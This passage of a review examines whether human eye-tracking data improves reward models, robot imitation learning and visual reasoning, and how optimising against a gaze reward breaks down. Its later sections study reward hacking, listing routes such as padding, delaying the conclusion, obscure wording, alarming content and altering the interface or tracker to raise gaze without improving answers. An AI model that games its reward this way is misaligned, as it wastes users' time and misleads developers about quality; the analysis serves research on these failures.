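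Bondar and colleagues also added predicted gaze for 30 more sentence pairs. The gaze predictor doesn't estimate durations, so the fair comparison is with a version that used only counts of eye movements, averaged across readers. Accuracy rose from 73.1 to 73.5 per cent on the unfamiliar sentences and stayed at about 76 per cent on familiar kinds of sentence. In this small test, predicted gaze added almost nothing, although recorded gaze had helped with the same task.

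### What predicted gaze can add

Suppose Ana and Ben read the same answer. Ana likes it, but Ben finds it confusing and reads several sentences twice. An eye tracker could record the difference, but a gaze predictor gives the same values for both readers because its only input is the text.

The reward model already has that text. Write X for the prompt and answer, f(X) for the predicted gaze, and Y for the reader's preference. Since X fully determines f(X),

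$$P(Y \mid X, f(X)) = P(Y \mid X)$$

Predicted gaze adds no information about what a particular reader will prefer beyond what is already in the text. A reward model that made perfect use of the text could not improve by also receiving predicted gaze. The readers of these answers gave no feedback beyond the preference labels, although Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe predicted gaze as implicit feedback.

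Real reward models are far from perfect, though, so predicted gaze can still raise their accuracy. With only about 6,000 training pairs, a model may fail to work out something useful that the text contains. The number of words in an answer is also fully determined by the text, but a model that is bad at counting might do better if it received that number directly. Predicted gaze could help in several ways:

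- The predictor learned from real people which words and sentences slow readers down. If people tend to dislike answers that are hard to read, this general knowledge could help predict their preferences.
- Parts of the predictors come from language models that had already learned from other text. They may pass on useful information about language that has nothing to do with eye movements.
- The projector adds about half a million trainable parameters, and GazeConcat gives the reward model a longer sequence to work with. Either could make training go better whatever the gaze values are.

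Only the first of these would support the idea that reward models benefit from data on human reading. The second seems unlikely to explain much, because the predictor passes at most five numbers per token to a model with many times more parameters. The third, the longer sequence, can't be the whole explanation, since GazeAdd raised accuracy without lengthening the sequence.

Some results suggest that the exact gaze values matter little. Some versions of GazeReward used all five measures from Li and Rudzicz's predictor, while others used only two, and the five-measure versions did better in just six of ten comparisons. In OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also found that predicted gaze differed little between preferred and rejected answers. But a reward model could still use patterns that don't show up in these averages, such as which words have long reading times.

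If predicted gaze mainly makes up for a shortage of training data, its benefit should shrink as the number of preference pairs grows. Lee and colleagues had a good opportunity to test this with UltraFeedback, which contains about 64,000 examples, but they would have needed a text-only baseline.

### Experiments that would settle it

Several control experiments could separate these explanations. Each would keep the rest of GazeReward the same and replace only the gaze values:

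| Replacement for predicted gaze | What it would mean if accuracy stayed as high |
|---|---|
| The same values, shuffled among the words of each answer | It doesn't matter which words have long reading times |
| Values from an unrelated answer | The values don't need to describe the answer at all |
| Output from a frozen model of similar size that never learned from gaze data | Training on eye movements is unnecessary |
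| The length and rarity of each word | A word list could replace the predictor |

The last replacement is worth trying because word length and rarity explain much of how long people look at words. If a word list works as well, developers who want better reward models have no reason to collect larger eye-tracking corpora.

None of the three papers that put predicted gaze into a reward model or used it to divide a reward reports any of these controls. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared GazeReward only with the same model without gaze. Lee and colleagues varied how they spread the values but always started from real predictions, and Galliamov and colleagues compared their methods only with an ordinary reward. Bondar and colleagues came closest by removing only the gaze distance from the extra term, but they didn't shuffle the distances among sentence pairs. Shuffling would have kept the penalty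 about the same size.

These experiments would need little compute. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained each reward model on a single graphics processor in 20 to 50 hours, so three runs with shuffled gaze would take 60 to 150 hours.

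## Gaze as a guide to where a model should attend

Developers can also use gaze to show a model which part of an image matters, and judge its performance separately by a game score, a finished task or a correct answer. Researchers have trained game-playing programs, robots and models that answer questions about images this way.

### Learning from a player's eyes

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of people doing it. The simplest version is behavioural cloning, in which the program takes what the person saw at each moment as input and learns to predict what the person did.

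A model that learns by copying people can fail when something in the picture merely accompanies the right action. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that learns from video filmed inside the cab, where a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The car may learn to brake when it sees that light, and on the road it would then never start braking. If an eye tracker shows that the driver was looking at a red traffic light, the car has a hint about the real reason for braking.

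The program can receive this hint as an extra input, such as a heat map of the person's gaze next to the image. It can also receive a masked copy of the image that hides whatever the person didn't look at. Both methods still need gaze data after training, when no person is there to provide it, so developers have to predict it. Developers can avoid this by adding a loss term that penalises the program for neglecting the places where the person looked, because that term needs gaze data only during training.

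Much of the early work used Atari video games. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues introduced AGIL, which has one pathway for the game image and another for a masked copy, and averages their outputs. They later released Atari-HEAD, a public dataset of people's gaze and actions while playing. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) retrained AGIL with the ordinary image in both pathways. It still beat behavioural cloning, so part of AGIL's advantage came from its larger network.

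### A loss that compares attention with gaze

Saran and colleagues' own method is the coverage-based gaze loss. It divides the screen into small areas and compares the share of gaze on each area, g, with the share of the network's response to it, f. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the total loss for one image is

$$L = -(1-\alpha)\log \pi(a \mid s) + \alpha \sum_i g_i \log \frac{g_i}{f_i}$$

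Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network assigns to the person's action a, given screen s. The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong action, the second is the gaze penalty, and α sets the balance between them.

Suppose a player of Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball against a wall of bricks, looks at the ball 80 per cent of the time and at the paddle 20 per cent. If a network puts 5 per cent of its response on the ball, 5 per cent on the paddle, and the rest on the bricks and score, its gaze penalty is 2.50. The penalty falls to 0.69 if the network puts 40 per cent on the ball and 10 per cent on the paddle.

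The loss indirectly penalises a network for responding to places the player ignored, because the shares f add up to 1 and any response to the bricks leaves less for the ball and the paddle. Saran and colleagues write that the loss doesn't penalise such responses, which is therefore only partly true. The penalty of 0.69 arises entirely because half the network's response is away from the ball and the paddle, and it reaches zero only when the two maps match.

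With 15 minutes of recorded play per game, the loss improved on behavioural cloning's scores by an average of 95 per cent across 20 games, compared with 10 per cent for AGIL. A network trained on Atari-HEAD predicted the gaze maps.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues got a much smaller improvement when they tested the same loss on 15 games. Behavioural cloning had done poorly on Atari-HEAD in their preliminary tests, so they recorded new players, 1,160 minutes in total. They also proposed their own loss, GABRIL, which penalises the squared difference between the network's response and a gaze map. The map includes where the player looked shortly before and after each moment, because players remember what they have just seen and look ahead to what they will need. The table shows the average change in score compared with behavioural cloning:

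| Method | Use of gaze | Ordinary games | Previous action shown on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | extra input | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| AGIL | masked copy of the image | +3.5% | +8.0% |
| Coverage-based gaze loss | extra loss | +1.4% | +0.8% |
| GABRIL | extra loss | +13.0% | +27.1% |
| OREO | none | +13.0% | +11.3% |

The drop from 95 to 1.4 per cent may partly reflect the better recordings. When behavioural cloning starts from a very low score, a few extra points are a large percentage gain. OREO, which doesn't need an eye tracker, matched GABRIL on ordinary games. It hides random objects during training so that the program can't rely on any one of them.

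GABRIL did better than OREO when the training images showed the player's previous action. Like the dashboard light, this label can mislead a program, which may learn to repeat the action it reads there. Saran and colleagues ran a similar test, and their loss function reduced the problem. But they added the labels to existing recordings, so the players couldn't have looked at them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also describe adding the labels to the training images. A driver can glance at a real dashboard light, so these tests probably make gaze look more reliable than it would be in a car.

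Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested GABRIL in a driving simulator, using 71 minutes of recordings. It improved on behavioural cloning by about 8 per cent on both familiar and new routes. They trained only one model per method, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to chance.

### Robots that learn from their operators

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to record where 20 people looked while they operated a robot and watched its camera feed on a screen. Each person did 40 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker or putting a pill in a case, 15 times each, which produced 12,000 demonstrations. The researchers then trained an existing robot-control model to copy the actions, with an extra loss of the same form as Saran and colleagues used. The trained robot receives no gaze data.

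The researchers tested 18 tasks with 100 attempts each. The average success rate rose from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent, with gains on every task. In half the attempts, they moved objects, changed their appearance or added distracting ones, and the success rate in those attempts rose by about as much, from 40.3 to 50.3 per cent.

On six of the tasks, they also replaced the recorded gaze with other targets:

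| What the extra loss tells the robot to attend to | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra loss) | 59.5% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |
| Predicted gaze from an off-the-shelf model | 67.2% |
| The centre of the image | 55.5% |
| All parts of the image equally | 49.5% |

These are close to the controls missing from the work on reward models. Two of the targets made the robot worse, so adding a loss doesn't help by itself. Predicted gaze gave more than half of the improvement, so a developer without an eye tracker could get much of the benefit. The researchers didn't try shuffled gaze.

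The benefit depends heavily on the weight of the extra loss. The results above used a weight of 0.001. At 0.01, the success rate on these six tasks was 58.0 per cent, slightly below the robot trained without gaze, and at 10 it was 38.0 per cent. The researchers seem to have chosen the weight using the same attempts they report as their main results, which would inflate those results. The six tasks gained 14.0 points on average and the other twelve gained 8.8, so most of the improvement doesn't come from choosing the weight this way.

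In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to predict where its human operator would look. The robot sees sharply only there, with larger and blurrier patches further out. This reduced the number of image patches from 324 to 20 and the computation needed for vision by 94 per cent.

Gaze-guided vision had a mixed effect on success. A real robot using it dropped a ball through a hoop in 62 per cent of attempts, compared with 64 per cent using uniformly sharp vision. When the researchers scattered other objects around, the figures were 56 and 48 per cent. The robot did slightly worse with gaze-guided vision at inserting a toothbrush into a hole, both with and without the clutter. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, too few to distinguish differences of this size from chance.

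### Reasoning about images

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can write plausible reasoning about things that aren't in the picture. One remedy is to train them to give image coordinates for each step of their reasoning, so that a claim about a red car comes with the car's location. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) investigated whether human gaze can teach models which locations to use.

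The researchers recorded the eye movements of 58 people in 7,109 trials as they read charts, counted objects or searched for something in a crowded scene. A large model then received each image, the question and the person's fixations, but not the correct answer, and wrote step-by-step reasoning with coordinates. The researchers discarded reasoning that reached a wrong answer. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, learned to imitate the remaining reasoning.

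The smaller model then went through reinforcement learning, in which 95 per cent of the reward was for correct answers and 5 per cent for the right format. Gaze played no part in this reward. The researchers compared several ways of using the fixations in the first stage:

| Fixations given to the large model | Accuracy after imitation | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Gaze alignment after reinforcement learning (bits) |
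|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| As suggestions, free to skip or add places | 65.3% | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| May skip fixations but not add places | 62.8% | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Must explain every fixation | 55.9% | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Must explain every fixation, from another example | 55.8% | not tested | not tested |

Gaze alignment measures how well the model's coordinates predict where people looked. A score of 1 bit means the coordinates typically make those places twice as likely as a random spread of points would. The best version scored 1.15 bits, or about 2.2 times as likely, compared with the researchers' human benchmark of 1.97 bits.

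Training with gaze gave the model a small lead in accuracy after imitation, but reinforcement learning removed it. The model's reasoning was still better grounded, which made it easier to check. In 74.9 per cent of cases, the image supported the model's claim and the coordinates were on or near the right object, compared with 70.5 per cent for the model trained without gaze. Another AI model made these judgements, and two people who checked a sample agreed with it about 85 per cent of the time.

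Reinforcement learning also raised alignment, from 0.84 to 1.15 bits with gaze suggestions and from 0.71 to 0.99 without any gaze. The reward did not encourage this. The models presumably learned to cite the places people look at because those places help answer the question.

### Why fixed recordings are harder to game

In all these experiments, training couldn't change where people had looked. Write θ for the model's adjustable parameters, D for the mismatch between the gaze map g and the model's attention f, and λ for its weight. The model then learns by minimising

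$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D(g, f_\theta)$$

The gaze map g does not depend on θ. A model that earns a reward for gaze on its own outputs instead learns by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[G(y)]$$

Here y is a model output and G(y) is how long people look at it, so the average reward depends on what the model produces. An image generator can attract looks by adding a bright red object to its pictures, but a robot can't add one to an existing recording.

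The mismatch D also reaches a minimum when the two maps agree, after which the model can gain nothing more from the gaze term. A reward for dwell time, by contrast, can keep growing as outputs get longer or more confusing. GazeDistrib's split of a reward among words is similarly limited, because the shares always add up to the same total. The task loss also still penalises a robot that looks in the right place but drops the cup.

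### What can still go wrong

Even a fixed recording includes glances unrelated to the task. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded episodes in which the player got distracted, but they acknowledge that experts sometimes look at irrelevant things. People also look back at a chart's legend because they have forgotten it, but a model that receives the whole image may not need to. When Sarch and colleagues made the large model explain every fixation, the smaller model learned to keep re-examining the image and often got stuck in loops. It did no better than it did with fixations from a different example.

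Gaze maps also leave out what people notice without looking at it. A Breakout player can keep track of the bricks while watching the ball. Saran and colleagues found that a program that had learned the game without human gaze attended to more of the screen than the human gaze map covered. A loss that reaches zero only when the program's attention map matches the gaze map discourages this wider attention. Sarch and colleagues' results suggest that adding places nobody had fixated can help. Accuracy after imitation rose from 62.8 to 65.3 per cent when the large model could do so.

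The problem is worse when gaze also controls what the robot can see. In one of Chuang and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot had to pick up a package and hang it on a small hook near the edge of its view. The version that predicted gaze and actions together often failed to look at the hook, so the hook stayed blurry. It succeeded in 30 per cent of attempts, compared with 68 per cent for a version with uniformly sharp vision.

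A model can also match the gaze map without using the information at the places people looked. For example, a network could respond strongly wherever the ball is but fail to register its direction. Banayeeanzade and colleagues similarly point out that a network could encode everything about gaze and discard what it needs to choose an action. This is a mild form of gaming, because the gaze loss improves without the model playing any better. The task loss discourages this, but less strongly when the gaze loss has a large weight, which may be why Pani and colleagues' robot did so badly at a weight of 10.

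Attention maps alone can't reveal this failure, because the loss trains the model to produce maps that look right. Saran and colleagues therefore also blurred small parts of the screen and measured how much the network's output changed. In Breakout, blurring the ball greatly changed the output of the network trained with gaze. In Ms. Pac-Man, the human gaze map had two centres of attention, and the network still missed one of them.

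### Choosing captions by a viewer's gaze

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VEGAS*, use gaze after training, to choose among captions that existing models have written for a video. Two people in the same kitchen may care about different things, and VEGAS looks for the caption that fits what a particular person was looking at. For a caption c, the full video V and a version G that keeps only the areas near the person's gaze, the score is

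$$\text{VEGAS}(c, G) = \log \frac{P(c \mid V)}{P(c \mid G)}$$

The score is the log probability that a vision-language model assigns to a caption given the full video, minus the log probability it assigns given only the areas near the gaze. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone looks at a bottle with a red cap. A caption about the cap has a log probability of −20 given the full video and −22 given only the areas near the gaze, so it scores 2. A caption about the window behind the bottle has log probabilities of −20 and −35, so it scores 15, because it depends on something the person ignored.

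The test used 332 clips from smart glasses that record the wearer's gaze, and 300 slides that people viewed in front of a webcam. For the clips, captions chosen using gaze had an average similarity in meaning to human captions of 0.718. Captions picked at random from the same pool, which came from three models, scored 0.705, and those from one model, Gemini, scored about 0.632. Gaze therefore added only 0.013 over random choice on the clips, and it added nothing on the slides.

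Even the small gain comes from a favourable test. The people who wrote the captions saw a red dot marking the wearer's gaze and were told to describe the action it emphasised. The researchers had also selected clips in which gaze made a large difference to the caption. But VEGAS did make the clips easier to find. When people's descriptions were used as search queries, the right clip was among the top five results 52.5 per cent of the time with VEGAS, compared with 48.4 per cent with randomly chosen captions.

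The captions in these tests couldn't affect the gaze, because the wearers had already finished looking. They could if smart glasses displayed captions while the wearer looked around. A caption that mentions the red cap may make the wearer look at the cap, which improves the caption's score even if the wearer had been more interested in the kettle. A system that only chooses among six ready-made captions has limited room to exploit this. But Chen and colleagues also propose turning VEGAS into a training objective, and a model trained on live gaze could learn to write captions that direct people's eyes to whatever the captions describe.

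## How optimisation exploits a gaze reward

A gaze measure can predict quality well in existing answers and still fail as a reward, because training changes which answers the model writes. In IFLLM, workers tended to prefer answers they had read further into, and Chang and colleagues think this is because people finish what they like. But nobody had trained the LLMs behind those answers to keep people reading. An LLM rewarded for that could save the useful sentence for the end, and people would then also finish answers they disliked.

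### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure occurs because the proxy contains something besides the target. Suppose a tracker's random error varies as much as true looking time does, and both follow a bell curve. If the tracker records 10 seconds more than average for an answer, people will on average have looked at it for only 5 seconds more. Choosing answers with higher recorded times therefore still increases true looking time, but by less than the recorded difference. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this depends on large errors being rare. If they are common enough, the proxy and the target are negatively correlated among the highest values.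 A webcam tracker that sometimes freezes and records a full minute on one word would cause this kind of problem, because most of the highest recorded times would come from freezes.

In extremal failure, selection pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among answers of 50 to 150 words, a longer reading time may well go with more useful detail. A 3,000-word answer takes over 12 minutes to read, but few people who want to descale a kettle need that much detail. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), typical outputs avoid this failure, but optimising too hard produces atypical ones. The failure is hard to anticipate because the proxy appears to work in the data the developer already has.

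Causal failure occurs when gaze and quality rise together but raising gaze doesn't raise quality. Informative answers take longer to read and are more useful, because the information causes both. Padding adds reading time but no information, so even in a short answer, it increases gaze without improving quality. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. A chatbot interface could do this by enlarging the area of interest around an answer, so that the software counts glances at the margin as reading.

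Adversarial failure involves another agent with its own goals. Chang and colleagues required workers to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and screened out workers with too little gaze on the answers. A worker who guessed this could keep their eyes on the text while thinking about something else. If a chatbot quotes a company's web pages, the company could write them to hold readers' gaze. An AI system that pursued longer looks as a goal would also be an example, but regressional, extremal and causal failures can occur without any agent having such a goal.

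### Picking the most-viewed of many answers

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise a reward. The LLM writes n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. An invented example shows how this can help at first and then do harm.

Let Q be the quality of an answer's content and C its conspicuousness. Both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent of each other. Gaze time G and usefulness U are

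$$G = 0.4Q + 0.9C, \qquad U = Q - 0.15C^2$$

A little conspicuousness hardly matters, but an answer far from the average in either direction is less useful. The correlation between gaze and usefulness is about 0.40 across ordinary answers, so gaze would look like a reasonable predictor. To find out what happens to U when the system picks the highest G:

1. The variance of G is 0.4² + 0.9² = 0.97, so its standard deviation is 0.985. Write z for the number of standard deviations by which an answer's gaze time exceeds the average.
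2. An answer at z has an expected Q of (0.4 / 0.985)z = 0.406z. Its expected C is (0.9 / 0.985)z = 0.914z, with a remaining variance of 1 − 0.914² = 0.165.
3. Its expected C² is the square of the expected C plus the remaining variance, or 0.835z² + 0.165.
4. Its expected usefulness is therefore 0.406z − 0.15(0.835z² + 0.165), which is 0.406z − 0.125z² − 0.025.
5. A randomly picked answer has an expected usefulness of −0.15. Subtracting this gives the change in usefulness, 0.406z − 0.125(z² − 1).

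The last step is to average over the values that z takes when it is the highest of n draws. If z_n is that highest value, the expected change is

$$\Delta U_n = 0.406\,\mathbb{E}[z_n] - 0.125\left(\mathbb{E}[z_n^2] - 1\right)$$

| Candidates (n) | Average z_n | Average z_n² | Effect of higher Q | Effect of higher C² | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.00 | +0.23 | 0.00 | +0.23 |
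| 16 | 1.77 | 3.41 | +0.72 | −0.30 | +0.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.63 | +1.32 | −1.21 | +0.11 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 19.30 | +1.78 | −2.29 | −0.51 |

The benefit from quality grows in proportion to z, while the harm from conspicuousness grows with its square, so the harm eventually exceeds the benefit. Usefulness peaks at about 15 candidates, and beyond roughly 2,500, an answer picked at random would be more useful. Gaze time rises all the way down the table (figures are rounded), so a developer who monitored only gaze would think the system was steadily improving.

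### Measured overoptimisation

Researchers have measured the same rise and fall with ordinary reward models, which learn from preferences rather than gaze. The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgements would have cost too much, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They labelled pairs of answers with it and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised an LLM against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing.

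They tracked the amount of optimisation with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. It is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for 16 candidates and 10.5 for 100,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, these formulas describe the gold score R:

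$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constant α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Under best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). The score in the gaze example follows almost the same curve, because z_n is about 1.3 times d in every row of its table.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal failure. They point out that with ordinary noise, regressional failure slows progress but can't by itself lower the gold score. Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. A larger LLM gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount.

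The reward models hardly did better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold may not carry over to other set-ups, but IFLLM has only 695 pairs of answers with a stated preference.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

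$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, the data limit the gain to 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, raising K above 8.7 nats doesn't raise the limit further, but it does give the model more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

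They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, smaller ones of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The best gain grew with the square root of ln M, as the theory predicts, but for the smallest reward model ln M itself fitted almost as well. The experiment also used a reward model in place of people, and it selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training an LLM.

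DPO doesn't avoid the problem, even though it works from a fixed list of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods. In this case GPT-4 judged the answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the harm as inevitable for both kinds of training once a model has moved far enough against an imperfect proxy. (Reward hacking is another name for gaming a reward.)

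### What a penalty for drifting prevents

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, writes the objective with the usual penalty for straying from the original model as

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is the original. This β is the weight of the penalty and has nothing to do with Gao and colleagues' β. The best possible model under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

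Suppose an LLM puts its conclusion last in 10 per cent of its answers, and people look at those answers for 20 seconds and at the others for 15. If the reward is looking time and the penalty coefficient β is 2 seconds per nat, optimisation multiplies the odds of a late conclusion by e^(5/2), or about 12, which raises the share of such answers from 10 to 58 per cent. If β is doubled, the share rises only to 28 per cent. No penalty, however large, would bring it below the original 10 per cent, because late conclusions still earn more reward.

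A drift penalty works best against outputs that the original model almost never produces, so it protects much better against gibberish than against a familiar bad habit. A model that switches entirely to a style it used to produce with probability p moves by ln(1/p) nats. Always putting the conclusion last would move it 2.3 nats if it originally did so 10% of the time, while always writing a kind of gibberish with an original probability of one in a trillion would move it 27.6. The penalty also doesn't constrain anything outside the text, such as a page layout that another program chooses.

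Sometimes even a little optimisation does harm. In the best-of-n example, suppose people look at better answers for less time, so the weight on Q is −0.4 instead of 0.4. Picking the most-viewed of 16 answers then lowers usefulness by 1.02. A drift penalty would reduce the loss, but the developer would do better not to use the reward at all. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that the penalty limits the damage from a bad proxy but doesn't fix the proxy.

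Experiments mostly support this. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an LLM with eight billion parameters on scores from another LLM, using four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Scores from a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

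A tight limit can also push a model towards crude tricks. In the work on DPO, models under tight limits relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not fix the overoptimisation. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies training on automatically checked answers, ordinary training had reduced cheating in one setting. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cancelled that reduction by pulling the model back towards the original model's mix of honest and cheating answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

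Other methods may work better than a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training towards solutions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward, on the reasoning that the reward model tends to be more accurate there.

### Ways to raise gaze without improving an answer

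No published experiment seems to have trained a text or image generator on live gaze and then checked separately whether its outputs had improved. The routes below are therefore inferred from what is known to lengthen looks and from how other rewards have failed. Each needs control over something different:

| Route | What the system must control | Possible response to a question about descaling a kettle |
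|---|---|---|
| Padding | Length | Starts with the history of kettles |
| Obscure wording | Words and sentence structure | Recommends "dissolution of the calcareous deposit" |
| Delayed conclusion | Order | Gives the amount of vinegar in the last line |
| Conspicuous layout | Formatting, images or position on the screen | Adds a large red warning triangle |
| Alarming content | Choice of facts and tone | Opens with house fires |
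| Favouring viewers who look longer | Who keeps using the system, or whose data count | Puts off people who read quickly |
| Changing the recording | The interface or the tracker's settings | Enlarges the area of interest around the answer |

Padding an answer raises its total dwell time, unless people skip the padding. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of such training, lists repetitive and overly verbose text among the usual signs of reward hacking. Gao and colleagues also mention other experiments in which optimised LLMs wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

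Training on gaze doesn't always lead to padding. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, DPO with gaze and mouse data reduced the average answer length from 228.6 to 206.6. Their random forest had learned from stated preferences, so it could count extra reading time against an answer. Training directly on the stated preferences also shortened answers (to 208.8), so the workers may simply have liked shorter answers.

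A developer can block padding by rewarding time per word instead, but obscure wording raises that measure. LLMs may be able to learn to write this way. *Controlling reading ease with gaze-guided text generation*, a 2026 study by Säuberli and colleagues cited by Chang and colleagues, used gaze to guide LLMs towards text of different readability. If gaze can be used to make text easier to read, reversing the sign of the reward could make it harder.

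Putting the conclusion last can raise a gaze reward without adding words or using harder ones. The reader has to go through the whole answer to find the one line they need, which increases both the dwell time and the furthest point they reach. In IFLLM, the furthest point reached was a sign of preference, but its effect levelled off once people had read a lot. A reward model trained on these data would therefore probably not keep rewarding ever longer answers, though it could still reward a short answer with the important part at the bottom.

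People look at the same text differently depending on where it is placed. In IFLLM, workers went through the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. On the right, they concentrated on the opening words, while on the left they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. A system that chose where to place an answer, or which words to bold, could therefore change the gaze data without changing what the answer says.

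A system can attract a user's gaze with alarming content that is true, as long as it can choose which facts to mention. For example, electrical faults in kettles can cause fires, so an answer that opened with that fact would pass a fact-check even if the user only wanted to remove limescale.

Average dwell time can rise when the audience changes, even if no one looks for longer. Suppose 50 slow readers spend 20 seconds on an answer and 50 fast readers spend 10, for an average of 15. If half the fast readers give up on the chatbot, the average rises to 16.7 seconds. The total falls from 1,500 to 1,250 seconds, so losing these readers raises the reward only if the reward is an average. Training on single answers wouldn't normally encourage driving readers away, since the reward for one answer doesn't depend on who returns later. However, a developer who compared two versions of a chatbot by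 average dwell time could pick the one that had lost more fast readers.

A system that controls the interface could change the recorded gaze without changing where people look. Background colour and screen position both affect tracking error, so switching to dark mode or moving an answer could shift recorded gaze onto that answer. WebGazer is especially vulnerable because it learns by assuming that people look where they click. If an interface got people to click in one place while looking at another, the tracker would learn to match eye images to the wrong screen positions.

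None of these routes requires the system to want longer looks or know that a reader exists. An LLM's answers vary, and some happen to put the conclusion late or use a long word. If people look at those answers for longer, training makes them more likely. It would do the same for a clear explanation that people lingered over, because the training procedure receives only a number for each answer, without the reason for it.

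### Patterns that evolved under live gaze

Psychologists have come closest to testing a live gaze reward, using an evolutionary algorithm instead of a trained model. In *A Gaze-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm to Study Aesthetic Evaluation of Visual Symmetry* (2016), by Makin, Bertamini and colleagues, a computer produced patterns of 12 grey dots. Virtual genes set how far the dots were from perfect symmetry and how the pattern was tilted.

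Each person started with 48 random patterns. In every generation they saw 16 patterns, four at a time for about five seconds. The program scored each one mainly by how long the person fixated on it, and estimated scores for the other 32 from their genetic similarity to those 16. It then replaced the 32 lowest-scoring patterns with offspring of higher-scoring ones, adding random mutations. After 20 generations, the researchers looked at which genes had spread.

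The result depended on what each of three groups of 18 people had been told to do. Symmetry increased most when people looked for symmetrical patterns, less when they looked for patterns they preferred, and not at all when they looked freely, without instructions. Most people rate symmetrical patterns as more beautiful than random ones, so without instructions the gaze reward failed to select for something that people generally like. Chatbot users have their own reasons for looking, which change from one question to the next.

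Makin and colleagues also report that in pilot runs they could drive evolution in whichever direction they wanted, for example towards vertical patterns. This shows that the method works in a laboratory test, but in a public system it would let people steer the training by choosing where to look.

*Investigating preferences for color-shape combinations with gaze driven optimization method* (Holmes and Zanker, 2013) evolved coloured circles, triangles and squares in a similar way. Six people looked for the most pleasing shape, and each shape's score was the share of the display time a person spent fixating it. Individuals had consistent preferences across runs but agreed little with each other, so a model trained on everyone's average gaze would lose much of what these people liked.

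These experiments left little room for gaming. The dot patterns were all the same grey, and no gene could make one flash or grow. But the coloured shapes differed in how much they stood out, since yellow was nearly as bright as the white background and blue was far darker. Holmes and Zanker acknowledge that eye movements reflect both how much something stands out and how attractive it is, so some colours may have spread because they were easy to see. An image generator can change any pixel, which gives it many more ways to make an image stand out.

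### Text that exploits a gaze predictor

When the reward is based on predicted gaze, a system can exploit it by changing only the text. The predicted reading time is the true reading time plus the predictor's error, so text whose reading time the predictor greatly overestimates can get as much reward as text that people would look at for longer.

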